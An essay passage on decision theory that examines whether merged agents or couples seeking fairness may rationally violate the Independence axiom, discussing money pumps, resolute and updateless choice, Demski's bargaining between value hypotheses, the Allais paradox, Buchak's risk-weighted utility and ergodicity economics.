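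These limits give Independence real content, but much of it now comes from a judgement about which differences it is rational to care about. Baccelli and Mongin find the word "rational" ambiguous here. It might mean only that the agent's choices are consistent given what she cares about, or it might mean that she is right to care about it. The first standard is easy to meet, and decision theory doesn't usually try to settle the second.

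Baccelli and Mongin also discuss the philosopher James Dreier's objection that a good reason for a preference may not be the agent's own reason. For example, a mother might toss a coin only so that neither child can blame her. Respect for fairness could then justify her behaviour without explaining it. On this view, we should treat two outcomes as different only if the agent actually prefers one to the other. Baccelli and Mongin consider this the best of the proposed principles.

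It is hard to apply even to the mother, though. No one can offer her a direct choice between "Abbie wins a fair toss" and "Abbie gets the treat without one", because a toss that is sure to favour Abbie isn't fair. So we have to ask her which she prefers, or infer it from the preference for tossing that we were trying to explain.

Recording only whether there was a fair toss doesn't help either. If the only coin available lands heads 60% of the time, the mother may well prefer tossing it to choosing outright, and prefer a 55% coin to the 60% one. To rank these options, she needs a value for each set of odds. Baccelli and Mongin recommend testing a redescription by developing it into a complete theory of this kind, and the complete theory of the mother's fairness puts chances back into the outcomes.

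### What each side has to accept

A defender of Independence can count chances as part of outcomes. This need not be a trick, since some philosophers regard chances as real features of the world, which a person could value for their own sake. The couple and the AIs' successor then satisfy Independence, but so could almost any agent unless the defender also says which attitudes to chance are rational. The defender could let agents value chances for their own sake only when the resulting preferences are concave over lotteries. That rule would exclude some preferences, but the defender would then agree with Garrabrant about every choice the couple might make, and they would differ only over what to call utility.

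The alternative is to exclude chances from outcomes but allow such things as the method of choosing. Schwarz similarly prefers to keep the simple expected utility rule and constrain the utility function. Independence then rules out some preferences, though the mother who wants an impartial procedure may still satisfy it. The couple and the successor violate it, so a defender of Independence has to argue here that they are irrational and can't say that their violation was only apparent.

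Critics of Independence who keep a plain list of outcomes (Atlanta, Boston, California) need a weaker axiom to replace it, and no candidate so far yields exactly the concave preferences they want. They also have to hold that two procedures with the same odds are equally good, so they must be as content with the kindergarten teacher as with the coin. This is a serious drawback if the aim is to explain why parents toss coins, but it doesn't matter for two AIs that want only paperclips and staples, since they don't care which procedure is used.

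## Can an agent that violates Independence be exploited?

Critics who keep a plain list of outcomes admit that Garrabrant's couple violate Independence. The standard objection to such agents is that they do badly by their own standards. As Schwarz presents the objection in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, anyone whose preferences violate the axioms is disposed to make a series of choices guaranteed to leave them worse off than they could have been.

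A money pump is a series of trades that exposes a disposition to end up with something strictly worse than an option one had all along. In the example in *Risk*, someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. She starts with C, pays a penny to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. She now has C again and is three pence poorer. The sum is trivial, but she could have kept C and paid nothing.

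### Charging Alice and Bob twice

A trader can charge Alice and Bob for reversing a preference, even though their preferences aren't circular. They choose Boston over Atlanta if California is impossible, but they prefer Atlanta as their fallback if Bob has an 80% chance of a job in California. Suppose they start with a contract that sends them to California if Bob gets the offer and to Boston if he doesn't.

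1. The trader offers to replace Boston with Atlanta in the contract for a small fee. They prefer the plan with Atlanta, so they pay.
2. The employer turns Bob down. The couple now hold a contract for Atlanta.
3. The trader offers to replace Atlanta with Boston for another small fee. Comparing the two cities afresh, they prefer Boston, so they pay again.

With the illustrative utilities from earlier, a fee that lowers each partner's utility by 0.01 is small enough that the couple makes both trades. The table compares this couple with one that refuses to trade.

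| News | Couple that trades | Couple that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Bob gets the offer | California, after one fee | California |
| Bob gets no offer | Boston, after two fees | Boston |

The couple that trades is worse off whatever the employer decides. The trader needs no inside information, because he can make the first offer without knowing whether Bob will get the job.

A successor to the paperclip and staple AIs could lose much more. Suppose it scores lotteries by the geometric mean, with zero utility for certain failure, and its coin toss selects staples. Accepting this result scores 0, because it leaves no chance of paperclips, while another toss would score about 0.255. If the successor ignores the earlier toss when it compares these options, it will pay to toss again, and it will keep paying after every result until it has nothing left. The mother in Machina's story faces the same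 temptation, but she refuses when the losing child asks for a second toss.

### Hammond's result

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond showed that Independence follows from two conditions on how an agent acts over time. *On The Independence Axiom*, in which Kendiukhov treats this as the best argument for the axiom, states them as follows:

- **Dynamic consistency.** The agent carries out the plan it made before it learned anything.
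- **Consequentialism.** At each point, the agent's choice depends only on what is still possible from there. (This has nothing to do with the ethical theory of the same name.)

The couple's case shows how the proof works. Alice and Bob would choose Boston if Atlanta were the only alternative. After a failed offer, these are the only cities left, so consequentialism requires them to choose Boston then too. By dynamic consistency, Boston must already have been the fallback in their plan. So they must have preferred an 80% chance of California with Boston otherwise to the same chance of California with Atlanta otherwise. The same reasoning applies to any third option at any probability, so they must still prefer Boston when both cities are mixed with the same option in the same proportion, as Independence requires. The proof also assumes that choosing a plan amounts to choosing directly between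 the lotteries that the available plans produce.

Kendiukhov points out that this makes Independence sufficient for avoiding the pump, given consequentialism, but not necessary. The trader profits when the couple depart from their plan. If they always followed it, they would refuse the trade back to Boston and pay one fee for a change they wanted. So an agent can keep dynamic consistency, give up consequentialism and violate Independence without being exploited in this way.

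Gustafsson's argument against reversals like the couple's involves no trader and no loss of money. It uses two principles. The first is that a rational agent never follows a plan if it could follow another whose prospect it prefers. This applies at every point the agent might reach, before and after the news. The second is that rational preferences never force anyone to break a requirement of rationality. If the couple would go to Boston after a failed offer, before the news they are following a plan they rank below the plan with Atlanta. If they would go to Atlanta, after the news they are following a plan they rank below going to Boston. They break the first principle either way, so by the second principle their preferences are irrational.

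This argument depends on whether the couple who go to Atlanta still prefer Boston when they go, so refusing to trade doesn't answer it.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen contrasted three ways in which an agent might deal with such conflicts:

- A **naive** chooser picks the plan that looks best now and ignores the possibility that it will later change course.
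- A **sophisticated** chooser predicts what it will want at each later point and chooses the best course that it will actually carry out. It does this by backward induction, starting from the last decision and working back to the first.
- A **resolute** chooser picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, even where a fresh evaluation would favour something else.

The couple who paid twice were naive. A sophisticated couple would foresee that if no offer came, they would pay to switch from Atlanta back to Boston. Buying the Atlanta contract would then leave them with Boston and two fees to pay, so they would turn it down. They would keep their money but end up with the plan they like less, in which Boston is the fallback.

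A sophisticated successor also knows that it will want to toss its coin again after any result, so an early toss is pointless. It will wait until the last moment it can toss, when the result has to stand. If there is no last moment, it may never start on either goal.

Kendiukhov originally wrote that sophisticated choosers are immune to money pumps. The philosopher Elliott Thornley corrected him in the comments in 2026, writing that in a money pump, as usually defined, agents pay for something they could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance what choices they would face. This can happen to sophisticated choosers, and Kendiukhov added a note accepting the point.

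Gustafsson describes a case in which they do. In a version with Alice and Bob, the couple can pay a small fee before the employer decides for a binding contract that sends them to Atlanta if the offer fails. If they don't buy it, they can choose either city once they know the employer's decision.

| Course of action | Alice expects | Bob expects | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the binding contract for Atlanta | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.291 |
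| Wait, then choose Boston | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Wait, then choose Atlanta | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.302 |

A sophisticated couple know that if they wait, they will choose Boston, so they compare 0.291 with 0.270 and buy the contract. The fee only protects them from their own later choice. They could have waited and then chosen Atlanta without paying anyone, and both would have expected more. The resolute couple do this.

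People do pay for commitments of this sort, and two spouses who don't fully trust each other might be wise to. Paying is harder to excuse in a single agent that knows what it wants. But an AI that can rewrite its own program could make itself stick to the plan, so it may need to spend almost nothing on the commitment. Garrabrant has suggested that systems able to understand and modify themselves might quickly come to behave this way, though he did not expect learned systems to do so before people lose control of them.

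### Caring about what might have happened

Garrabrant anticipated the money pump in his 2022 post and answered that Alice and Bob don't want to switch to Boston after the offer fails. Bob did very well in the possible worlds where he got the job, so he can accept a worse result in this one. When the couple judge what is fair, they count what happens in other possible worlds, even after learning that those worlds aren't actual.

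He calls such a couple updateless. When they learn that there is no offer, they stop planning to live in California, but they keep choosing by the policy that was best before the news. This need not make them stubborn, since their policy could have been "Atlanta, unless Alice's firm closes its office there", and they would then follow that.

A month later, Garrabrant made a much broader claim in a comment under the forum question *why the focus on expected utility maximisers*. As far as he knew, every argument for utility assumes or implies that after an observation one stops caring about the possible worlds where it went differently. He thought this was a mistake, and that the discovery of updatelessness should have led people to reconsider utility theory as a whole. He stressed that he meant a mistake in the theory, which is a much stronger claim than that humans lack utility functions.

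Hammond's proof fits the description well, because consequentialism requires the couple to treat California as if it had never been possible. The simplest argument for Independence, that a lottery yields only one of its prizes, does not refer to observations, but it also assumes that only what actually happens should count. Garrabrant's claim is therefore a fair description of what these arguments have in common, but it does not show that the assumption is wrong.

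One reader found it crazy to choose an action on the basis of something the action can't affect, since an agent that has seen a coin land heads can do nothing for the world where it landed tails. Garrabrant replied that an agent can sometimes make an observation and still influence what happens in the possibilities it seems to have ruled out. He admitted that the coin toss under discussion wasn't such a case, but argued that because people reject the step from "this didn't happen" to "this no longer matters" in some cases, they should be open to agents that reject it in others.

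### Where updatelessness came from

Updatelessness has long been connected with doubts about Independence. In *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009), Dai noticed that the axiom does not seem to make sense for indexical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about where or when one is in the world rather than about what the world is like.

Suppose, for instance, that two robots with the same program wake up in two identical huts, and neither can tell which hut it is in. A hiker is lost on either the north slope or the south slope, with equal probability. Each robot can search the north slope, the south slope, or the slope nearest its hut, which is north for one robot and south for the other. Because they have the same program, they make the same choice. If they both search north or both search south, they find the hiker half the time. If they each search the nearest slope,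 they always find the hiker. To each robot, this last option is an even chance of searching north or south, and it is better than searching either slope for certain.

The robots seem to prefer randomizing because both searches really take place, so each can add to the value of the other. In an ordinary lottery, the agent receives only one of the prizes. The robots can also satisfy Independence if they treat everything that happens on the mountain as a single outcome and compare the chances of finding the hiker. Dai's observation therefore limits where the axiom applies. It doesn't exempt Alice and Bob, since they are uncertain about what an employer will do, not about where they are.

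Dai wrote in a comment on *On The Independence Axiom* that updateless decision theory came partly from asking this question. Another forum member had pointed out that the difficulty extends to more general kinds of uncertainty, and Dai wrote up the theory two months later. The theory still maximized expected utility under uncertainty about mathematical facts. He had called that a placeholder, and in 2026 he believed the problem was still open.

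The forum's introduction, *Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a more familiar motive, preventing an agent's desires from conflicting over time. Someone who sets an alarm at night but keeps pressing snooze in the morning has this problem.

### Gustafsson's dilemma

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) addresses foresight and resoluteness, two of the standard objections. Thornley summarizes his case against resolute choice as a dilemma. If the resolute couple still prefer Boston when they leave for Atlanta, they are acting against their own preferences, which seems irrational. If they no longer prefer Boston, their preferences have changed, and avoiding exploitation by adopting new preferences doesn't defend the old ones.

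Kendiukhov replies that some agents do neither. His example is an investor who cares about the growth of her wealth over a whole sequence of bets, but the reply applies equally well to Alice and Bob. They preferred Boston only on the assumption that California was impossible from the start. They always ranked whole policies, and the policy of going to Atlanta after a failed offer was at the top both before and after the news, so they neither act against their ranking nor revise it.

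The reply is consistent, but it makes the couple's preferences after the failed offer depend on their history as well as on the lotteries still open to them. A defender of Independence can object that the couple escape the dilemma only by the same redescription of outcomes that critics of the axiom reject.

The couple could answer that the history matters because it shows which policy they are partway through carrying out, even though it doesn't make Atlanta any better or worse for either spouse. The two sides disagree about whether that is an acceptable reason.

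The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that the case against agents that violate Independence mixes two standards of success. The first is that an agent should at each moment bring about the prospect it then prefers. The second is that it should do well by the preferences it had at the start over the prospects then open to it. Neither standard alone supports the whole argument, and the two conflict for an agent that violates Independence. Gustafsson answers that they never conflict for expected utility maximizers, so if a violator can't meet both, the argument has succeeded. He is right if rational agents must meet both standards. But Garrabrant denies that an agent has to satisfy the preferences it would have after forgetting the other possibilities, and Gustafsson's answer gives him no new reason to accept that requirement.

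Wlodek Rabinowicz defends a more modest position in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000). He grants that a resolute chooser cannot be exploited, but argues that rationality does not require anyone to be resolute, because the rationality of actions is local, not global. Someone who re-evaluates at each step is therefore not making a mistake. Critics of Independence can accept this, because they only need to show that a resolute agent may be rational, not that everyone must be resolute. But if choosing Atlanta is irrational by Rabinowicz's local standard, they have to reject that standard.

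Another worry about resoluteness is that it might justify too many preferences, including cyclic ones. The person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could also avoid losing her three pence by adopting a policy of never making all three trades. If that were enough to make preferences rational, we couldn't use money pumps to argue for any axiom.

The agent with circular preferences differs from Alice and Bob in two ways. First, a resolute agent needs a best plan to stick to, and she has none, because whichever option she plans to end with, she prefers another. The couple have one because the geometric mean ranks all their policies from best to worst. Second, a trader can pump her without telling her anything, whereas the pump for Independence works only because the couple learn something between the two trades. The couple can avoid that pump by refusing to forget the lost possibilities,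 but the same refusal would not make her preferences any less circular.

### Updateless agents can maximize expected utility

If Garrabrant's answer works, a merged agent can violate Independence without being exploited. But updatelessness does little to explain why it should violate the axiom at all.

The best-known example of updateless behaviour is a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A very reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $50. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $1 million, but only if it has predicted that you would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails. Paying now gets you nothing, yet before the toss the policy of paying was worth

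½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $50 = $499,975,

and the policy of refusing was worth nothing. An updateless agent pays.

This doesn't violate Independence, though a reader of Garrabrant's comment at first thought it did. The reader's reasoning was that keeping $50 is better than losing it, but the ranking reverses when each is mixed with an even chance of the predictor's prize. The reader then realized that the two mixtures don't share a common part, because the prize is $1 million if you are the kind of person who pays and nothing if you aren't. The agent who pays is an ordinary expected utility maximizer who chooses between policies.

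In Alice and Bob's case the common part really is the same, because Bob's employer doesn't care which city they would fall back on, and California is equally good for them under both plans. So the axiom applies, and they violate it. Like the person who pays the predictor, they stand by an earlier policy, but only their wish for fairness explains why they ranked the policies as they did.

Most work on updatelessness keeps expected utility. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a forum overview, describes updateless decision theory as always maximizing expected utility as judged before seeing any evidence. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when agents keep their properties over time, and the results they sketch are for expected utility maximizers under several versions of the theory.

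Garrabrant accepted that the theory is usually stated this way but thought it didn't need to be. An updateless agent could have any complete ranking of lotteries, and it would follow the policy that leads to the lottery it ranks highest. A mother could be updateless whether her value function is the straight line or the dome, and in either case she would keep to her plan.

Another participant went further, arguing that an agent that chooses one policy for its whole existence makes only one decision. It has no other decisions to be consistent with, so there is no reason its preferences should take the form of expected utility. Garrabrant agreed. But the same reasoning would allow nearly any preferences, including circular ones, as long as the agent somehow picked a policy. The participant evidently saw this danger and thought that every decision theory needs some principle of coherence, even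 if nobody has yet stated it properly. On this view, updatelessness also has a serious gap, and expected utility is no more of a mistake than updatelessness.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

In the forum post *Geometric UDT* (updateless decision theory), the AI researcher Abram Demski tries to get the fairness of Nash bargaining without giving up the axioms. He starts with a problem in building a machine that must learn what people value. The machine assigns equal probability to two hypotheses, that people value rainbows and that they value puppies, and it will learn which is true within seconds of being switched on. Demski calls each hypothesis a nosy neighbor because, if people value puppies, they would want puppies even in the possible world where people value rainbows, and vice versa.

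| Policy | Utility if people value rainbows | Utility if people value puppies | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make whatever people turn out to value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

The updateless machine always makes rainbows, even when it knows that people value puppies, because rainbows are slightly easier to produce. This is the same problem the staple AI has, with hypotheses in place of AIs.

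Demski has the hypotheses bargain using Nash's method. If they can't agree, the machine does what an agent that updates on its evidence would do, which is to make whatever people turn out to value. In this example, neither hypothesis can improve on that fallback without making the other worse off, so the machine keeps the fallback and makes puppies for the people who value them.

He describes the proposal as consistent with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, unlike Garrabrant's geometric rationality. The chosen policy is Pareto optimal, so it maximizes expected utility under some assignment of probabilities to the hypotheses. Demski calls these probabilities a fair prior, and they are not the machine's honest probabilities.

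In the rainbow example, however, the fair prior can't select a policy, because it has to give rainbows a probability of 9/19, or about 0.47, and all three policies then have the same expected utility, 94.7. A machine that maximized expected utility would be indifferent between making what people value and always making rainbows, just as the successor on a flat stretch of the frontier was indifferent between paperclips and staples. The bargaining selects the policy, and that choice is then consistent with maximizing expected utility. On a curved frontier the fair prior could select a policy by itself, but finding that prior would still require the bargain.

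One reader thought the machine should just make rainbows, arguing that if any world is equally good under both hypotheses, there is no point in finding out which is true. Demski replied that the even odds express uncertainty about what people really value, and that his policy avoids a catastrophe if they turn out to value puppies. He also acknowledged that the method has a weakness when two hypotheses imply exactly opposite values. No policy is then better under both, so the product of gains can never rise above zero, and the machine may pass up improvements under all the other hypotheses.

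### Choices that leave both spouses worse off

Resoluteness also matters for an objection that concerns the members of a merged agent more than the agent itself. The objection comes from a debate about prioritarianism, the ethical view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A prioritarian applies a concave function f to each person's well-being before adding up the results, so gains count for less at higher levels of well-being.

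She can do this ex post or ex ante. The ex post version applies f to how well off each person ends up, and then takes the expectation. The successor that added the square roots of Alice's and Bob's cakes was prioritarian in this sense, and it turned down a coin toss that both of them wanted. The ex ante version takes each person's expectation first and applies f to that. If f is the logarithm, the ex ante value of a plan for two people is

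log EU₁ + log EU₂ = log(EU₁ × EU₂).

When both expected utilities are positive, this version of ex ante prioritarianism ranks lotteries exactly as Garrabrant's rule does with equal weights, because the logarithm of a product rises whenever the product does.

The ex ante version is attractive because, in a single choice, it never picks a plan if another would give everyone a higher expectation. The objection is that it can still end up with such a plan over a sequence of choices. Suppose Alice and Bob have a home that gives each of them a utility of 0.5. Next week a company will announce a new office in either Alice's home town or Bob's, with equal chances, and they could move there. If they moved, the one from that town would have a utility of 0.75 and the other would have 0.3.

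After the announcement, moving scores 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225, while staying scores 0.25. If they compare these options afresh, they will stay no matter which town the company picks.

| Policy | Alice expects | Bob expects | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay whatever happens | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Move only to Alice's town | 0.625 | 0.400 | 0.250 |
| Move only to Bob's town | 0.400 | 0.625 | 0.250 |
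| Move whatever happens | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.276 |

Before the announcement, both spouses would prefer to commit to moving, whatever is announced. The geometric mean also ranks that commitment higher beforehand, but after either announcement it ranks staying higher, so each spouse loses 0.025 in expectation. The original objection shows that this can happen with any strictly concave f, so switching to another such f doesn't help.

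Letting Alice and Bob randomize after the announcement reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The geometric mean is then highest when they move with a one in four chance. Under that policy, each expects about 0.506 before the announcement, which is better than staying for certain but still well short of 0.525.

A successor that added their utilities with equal weights would move in either case, because 0.75 + 0.3 is more than 0.5 + 0.5, and it would not need to remember any plan. This is an advantage of Independence. Expected utility maximizers with fixed weights can evaluate each decision on its own and still carry out the policy that was best at the start.

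Keeping to a policy also solves the problem for the geometric mean. Before the announcement, the policy of moving whatever happens has the highest product in the table, so an updateless couple choose it and stick to it. But if the company then picks Alice's town, they have to move there, which raises Alice from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers Bob from 0.5 to 0.3. This looks unfair, because by then they know the outcome and are helping the spouse who will be better off at the other's expense.

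This is serious for a prioritarian, because prioritarianism is the view that benefits to the worse off matter more. She may also find it strange to give weight to expectations she calculated without knowing a fact she now knows. Garrabrant's couple have less to explain, because they wanted to share prospects fairly, and the policy gave Bob the same prospects as Alice.

### How far back the standpoint lies

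A resolute agent follows a plan it settled on at some point, and what it does can depend on when that was. In the main example, Alice and Bob discussed their fallback after Bob heard about the job. Garrabrant also describes a version in which they don't discuss it in advance. Bob gets the offer, they decide to move to California, and overnight the money for the project disappears. Only then do they compare Atlanta and Boston. They might reason that they would have chosen Atlanta if they had considered a fallback earlier, and so go to Atlanta.

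But the couple cannot follow the policy they would have chosen in advance until they know when they would have chosen it, because the choice depends on the date. With the utilities used here, they choose Atlanta only if the chance of California is above one in eight. On the evening before the money disappeared, California was almost certain, so they would have chosen Atlanta. A month before Bob heard of the job, they would have chosen Boston, since the chance of such an offer may have been only 1%. At a still earlier date, they would also have had to consider all the jobs that Alice might have been offered, which could change the answer again.

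The resolute prioritarian has the same problem. She must evaluate plans from some privileged moment, but where a decision problem begins depends only on how someone has drawn it. Starting each agent at its own first choice does not solve the problem. Suppose that if the company picks Alice's town, she decides whether to move, that if it picks Bob's, he decides, and that neither has made a choice before. Both then start after the announcement and decide to stay, and together they bring about the policy that both like less. Starting everyone at the beginning of time would avoid this, but many people might never have existed, and it is doubtful that someone can have an expected level of well-being that includes the possibility of never living.

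Two AIs that actually merge are in a better position than the couple who never discussed their plans. Their agreement has a date, they both know the odds they accepted then, and they can write the policy into the successor's program. They also have good reason to make the successor resolute. A successor that kept spending resources on new coin tosses would use up what both AIs had contributed, so when they merged, each would have expected more from one that let the first result stand.

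## How this differs from other theories that drop Independence

Resoluteness can protect almost any agent that ranks whole policies from best to worst, so it is no reason to prefer the violation of Independence that a merger needs over any other. Most theories that drop the axiom come from the study of how people handle risk. In *On The Independence Axiom*, Kendiukhov cites these theories as evidence that the axiom is probably too strong, since several research programmes with different motives all relax it. Thornley replied that two of the examples, rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory, were proposed as models of how people behave, not of how they should.

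This evidence poses a further difficulty for a defender of merged agents. The theories relax Independence in different directions, and some of the best known still rule out preferring a coin toss to both of its possible results. Betweenness rules this out directly, and rank-dependent utility also rules it out.

### The Allais paradox

The economist Maurice Allais published the most famous case against Independence in 1953. Suppose one of 100 tickets will be drawn, and a person chooses first between A and B, then between C and D.

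| Option | 89 of the tickets | 10 of the tickets | The last ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |

Most people prefer B to A and C to D. But the 89 tickets pay the same within each pair, and the other eleven pay the same in C and D as in A and B. By Independence, anyone who prefers B to A should prefer D to C. In terms of utility, choosing B over A requires

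0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0) > 0.11u($1m),

and choosing C over D requires the opposite. No utility function for money satisfies both, however sharply it curves, so diminishing returns can't explain the pattern.

People usually explain the usual choices by saying that choosing D gives up a certain million, while A and B will probably both pay nothing. Counting regret as part of the outcome doesn't always rescue the axiom. *Risk* removes the regret by having the draw take place after the chooser's death, with the money going to children who never learn about the gamble. Someone who dislikes risk might still make the same choices in that case.

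Kendiukhov thinks the Allais choices are rational, because a sensible person looks at a gamble as a whole. He adds that a large safety net in one part of a gamble makes it reasonable to take more risk in the rest. A commenter pointed out that people do the opposite here, playing safe when the 89 tickets pay a million and taking the risk when those tickets pay nothing. So anyone who says the whole gamble matters also needs a rule for how it matters.

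### Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, proposes such a rule. Take a gamble that yields a better outcome x₂ with probability p and a worse outcome x₁ otherwise. Its expected utility is the utility of the worse outcome plus p times the possible gain. Buchak replaces p with a function of p:

REU = u(x₁) + r(p)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)].

The risk function r never falls as p rises, and it runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the agent maximizes expected utility. If r is convex, such as r(p) = p², the agent gives less weight to the possible gain and more to the worst case. If an agent with r(p) = p² values every dollar equally, a coin toss for $100 or nothing is worth 0.5² × $100, or $25, to that agent.

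With more outcomes, the agent starts with the value of the worst one and adds the increase in value from each outcome to the next best, weighted by r of the chance of doing at least that well. A gamble with a half chance of $1, a quarter chance of $2 and a quarter chance of $4 pays $2 on average, but the agent values it at 1 + r(½) × 1 + r(¼) × 2, or about $1.38.

The same risk function gives the usual Allais choices. *Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg 2017) discusses a version of the model in which $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities 0, 1 and 2. With r(p) = p², B has a value of 0.020 and A 0.012, while C has a value of 1 and D 0.990, so the agent chooses B and C. An expected utility maximizer with those utilities would choose B and D.

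Economists call rules of this form rank-dependent, because the weight on an outcome depends on its rank from worst to best. John Quiggin published one in 1982. His rule keeps a version of Independence restricted to gambles that put events in the same order, from worst prize to best. Buchak's version adds the agent's own probabilities for events and keeps them separate from the risk function, so her cautious agent does not think bad results more likely than they are.

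Buchak defends the rule with an account of how an agent chooses means to its ends. The agent has to judge how much it values each end and how likely each action is to achieve it. She argues that these judgements don't settle what to do, because the agent must also decide how much weight to give a guarantee of something fairly good against a chance of something much better. Expected utility theory allows only one answer, and she sees no more reason why rationality should require that answer than why it should require people to value particular things.

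She also uses a result by the economist Matthew Rabin against the standard explanation of caution. Suppose someone would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at any level of wealth. If they maximize expected utility, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount at all. Plenty of people would refuse the first bet, but hardly anyone would refuse the second no matter how large the prize.

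This is a good case for letting people differ about risk, but it concerns how one agent pursues its own goals and gives that agent no reason to care whose turn it is. Buchak compares her rule to the view that one may take $20 from the best-off person to give $10 to the worst-off, but not the reverse. Applied to a real group, however, such a rule depends only on what people end up with. One child has the treat and the other doesn't, whether or not the mother tossed a coin, so the rule gives her no reason to toss it.

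Another difference is that Garrabrant's rule avoids a problem that Thoma and Weisberg raise for Buchak's model. The Allais table lists only the prize money, but a full description of the outcomes would include everything the agent cares about, and even an agent certain to get a million doesn't know how its life will go. They found that, with the outcomes filled in one natural way, Buchak's model was risk-seeking instead of risk-averse. Buchak defended her treatment of the Allais choices in *Replies to Commentators* (2017). Garrabrant's rule doesn't have this problem because it uses each member's expected utility. If Bob's utility of 0.5 for Boston is an average over many ways that life in Boston might go, the couple's scores stay the same.

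### Ranking a lottery above its best outcome

One lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every prize, it gives at least as high a chance of that prize or something better. Buchak points out that her rule respects stochastic dominance and that a lottery's value always lies between the values of its worst and best outcomes. Her agents therefore never prefer a lottery to its best possible outcome.

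Garrabrant's couple can prefer a lottery to an option that dominates it. When California is impossible, they score Boston at 0.150 and Atlanta at 0.120, but they score a lottery with a one-third chance of Atlanta and a two-thirds chance of Boston at 0.160. Boston for certain dominates this lottery because they rank Boston above Atlanta. The extreme case is a group with one outcome that gives its two members utilities of 1 and 0 and another that gives them 0 and 1. The group scores both outcomes at 0, so it is indifferent between them. But a fair coin toss between them gives each member an expected utility of ½, so the group scores the toss at ½ × ½, or ¼.

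Buchak's cautious agent also has a value function that is convex over lotteries, whereas merging requires a concave one. The agent above is indifferent between a sure $25 and the toss for $100. If another coin flip decided which of the two it got, it would have a quarter chance of nothing, a half chance of $25 and a quarter chance of $100. It values this at 25r(¾) + 75r(¼), or $18.75, so it would pay up to $6.25 to avoid the extra flip. The value function is convex whenever the risk function r is convex, because mixing two lotteries averages the chances that go into r, and a convex function of an average is never more than the average of the function.

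Someone who accepts Buchak's theory can therefore consistently reject the merged agent's preferences. They can argue that, whatever happens, the couple will live in a city they rank no higher than Boston, so it is hard to see what the couple gains by risking Atlanta.

The couple's ranking of cities leaves out how each of them fares. Boston's score of 0.150 combines 0.3 for Alice with 0.5 for Bob, while the lottery gives them 0.4 each. In the extreme case, an outcome that gives both members nothing scores 0, and so do the two outcomes that satisfy one member completely, so the group ranks all three equally. But a fair toss between the two outcomes that satisfy one member scores ¼, while a toss between one of them and total failure scores 0. This difference can't be worked out from the ranking of sure outcomes, which is all the dominance argument uses.

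The couple respect dominance person by person. If one plan dominates another by both Alice's ranking and Bob's, each expects at least as much from it, so its geometric mean is never lower. They violate dominance only by the ranking they reach as a compromise. For a merger, that seems to be the point of the theory and not a defect. It is a problem for anyone who insists that the successor is one agent with its own view of which city is best, because that agent sometimes risks the worse city when it could have the better one.

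In *Fairness and risk attitudes*, Bradley and Stefansson (2023) examined whether unusual attitudes to risk could justify a fair lottery. In their example, two patients have an equal claim to a single donated kidney, and the common judgement is that the planner should draw lots. They asked which attitudes to risk and inequality, held by the planner and the patients, fit that judgement. In their view, a theory of chance-sensitive utility does better than the others. Their answer returns to the proposal that chances can affect how good an outcome is, and it suggests that risk aversion alone is not enough.

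Both kinds of violation can come from caring about what might have happened. Someone who wins nothing from D may mind that she could have had a certain million, and a child who loses the treat may mind never having had a chance of it. Bradley and Stefánsson treat Allais's example and Diamond's together for this reason, in work that adds counterfactuals to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory. But in Allais's case, a safe alternative makes the risky option look worse, while in Diamond's, the other person's chance makes the lottery look better.

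### Does the right evaluation depend on how wealth grows?

Kendiukhov's own argument against the axiom comes from ergodicity economics, a programme that the physicist Ole Peters and others have developed. Suppose someone bets all her money on a fair coin every round, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. Her expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so over time her money shrinks by about 5% a round. If she starts with $100, her expected wealth after 100 rounds is about $13,000, while her median wealth is about 52 cents. A few extremely lucky runs account for the difference.

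In Peters's programme, an agent maximizes the growth rate it would experience over time, not the average across imaginary copies of itself. It does this by finding a transformation of wealth for which the average over time equals the average across copies. When gains and losses multiply, the transformation is the logarithm, which gives Kelly betting. It is wealth itself when they add, as with a fixed fee for each job. How the agent should evaluate a gamble therefore depends on the process that governs its wealth. Kendiukhov concludes that such an agent violates Independence, because changing a component that two gambles share can change the process and reverse which gamble the agent prefers.

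One commenter doubted that this was a violation. Under multiplicative growth, an expected utility maximizer whose utility is the logarithm of its final wealth makes the same choices, and it satisfies Independence by construction. Its utility function stays fixed while its best policy changes with the circumstances.

Kendiukhov replied that the two agents differ under other dynamics. Suppose both have $1,000 and face additive gambles, including an even chance of winning $600 or losing $500. Peters's agent accepts this gamble because the average gain is $50. The logarithmic agent declines because ½ ln 1.6 + ½ ln 0.5 is negative. The commenter answered that the two agents nearly agree about bets that are small compared with their wealth. When they disagree, the logarithmic agent may better protect its long-run growth, since risking half of one's money can quickly lead to ruin.

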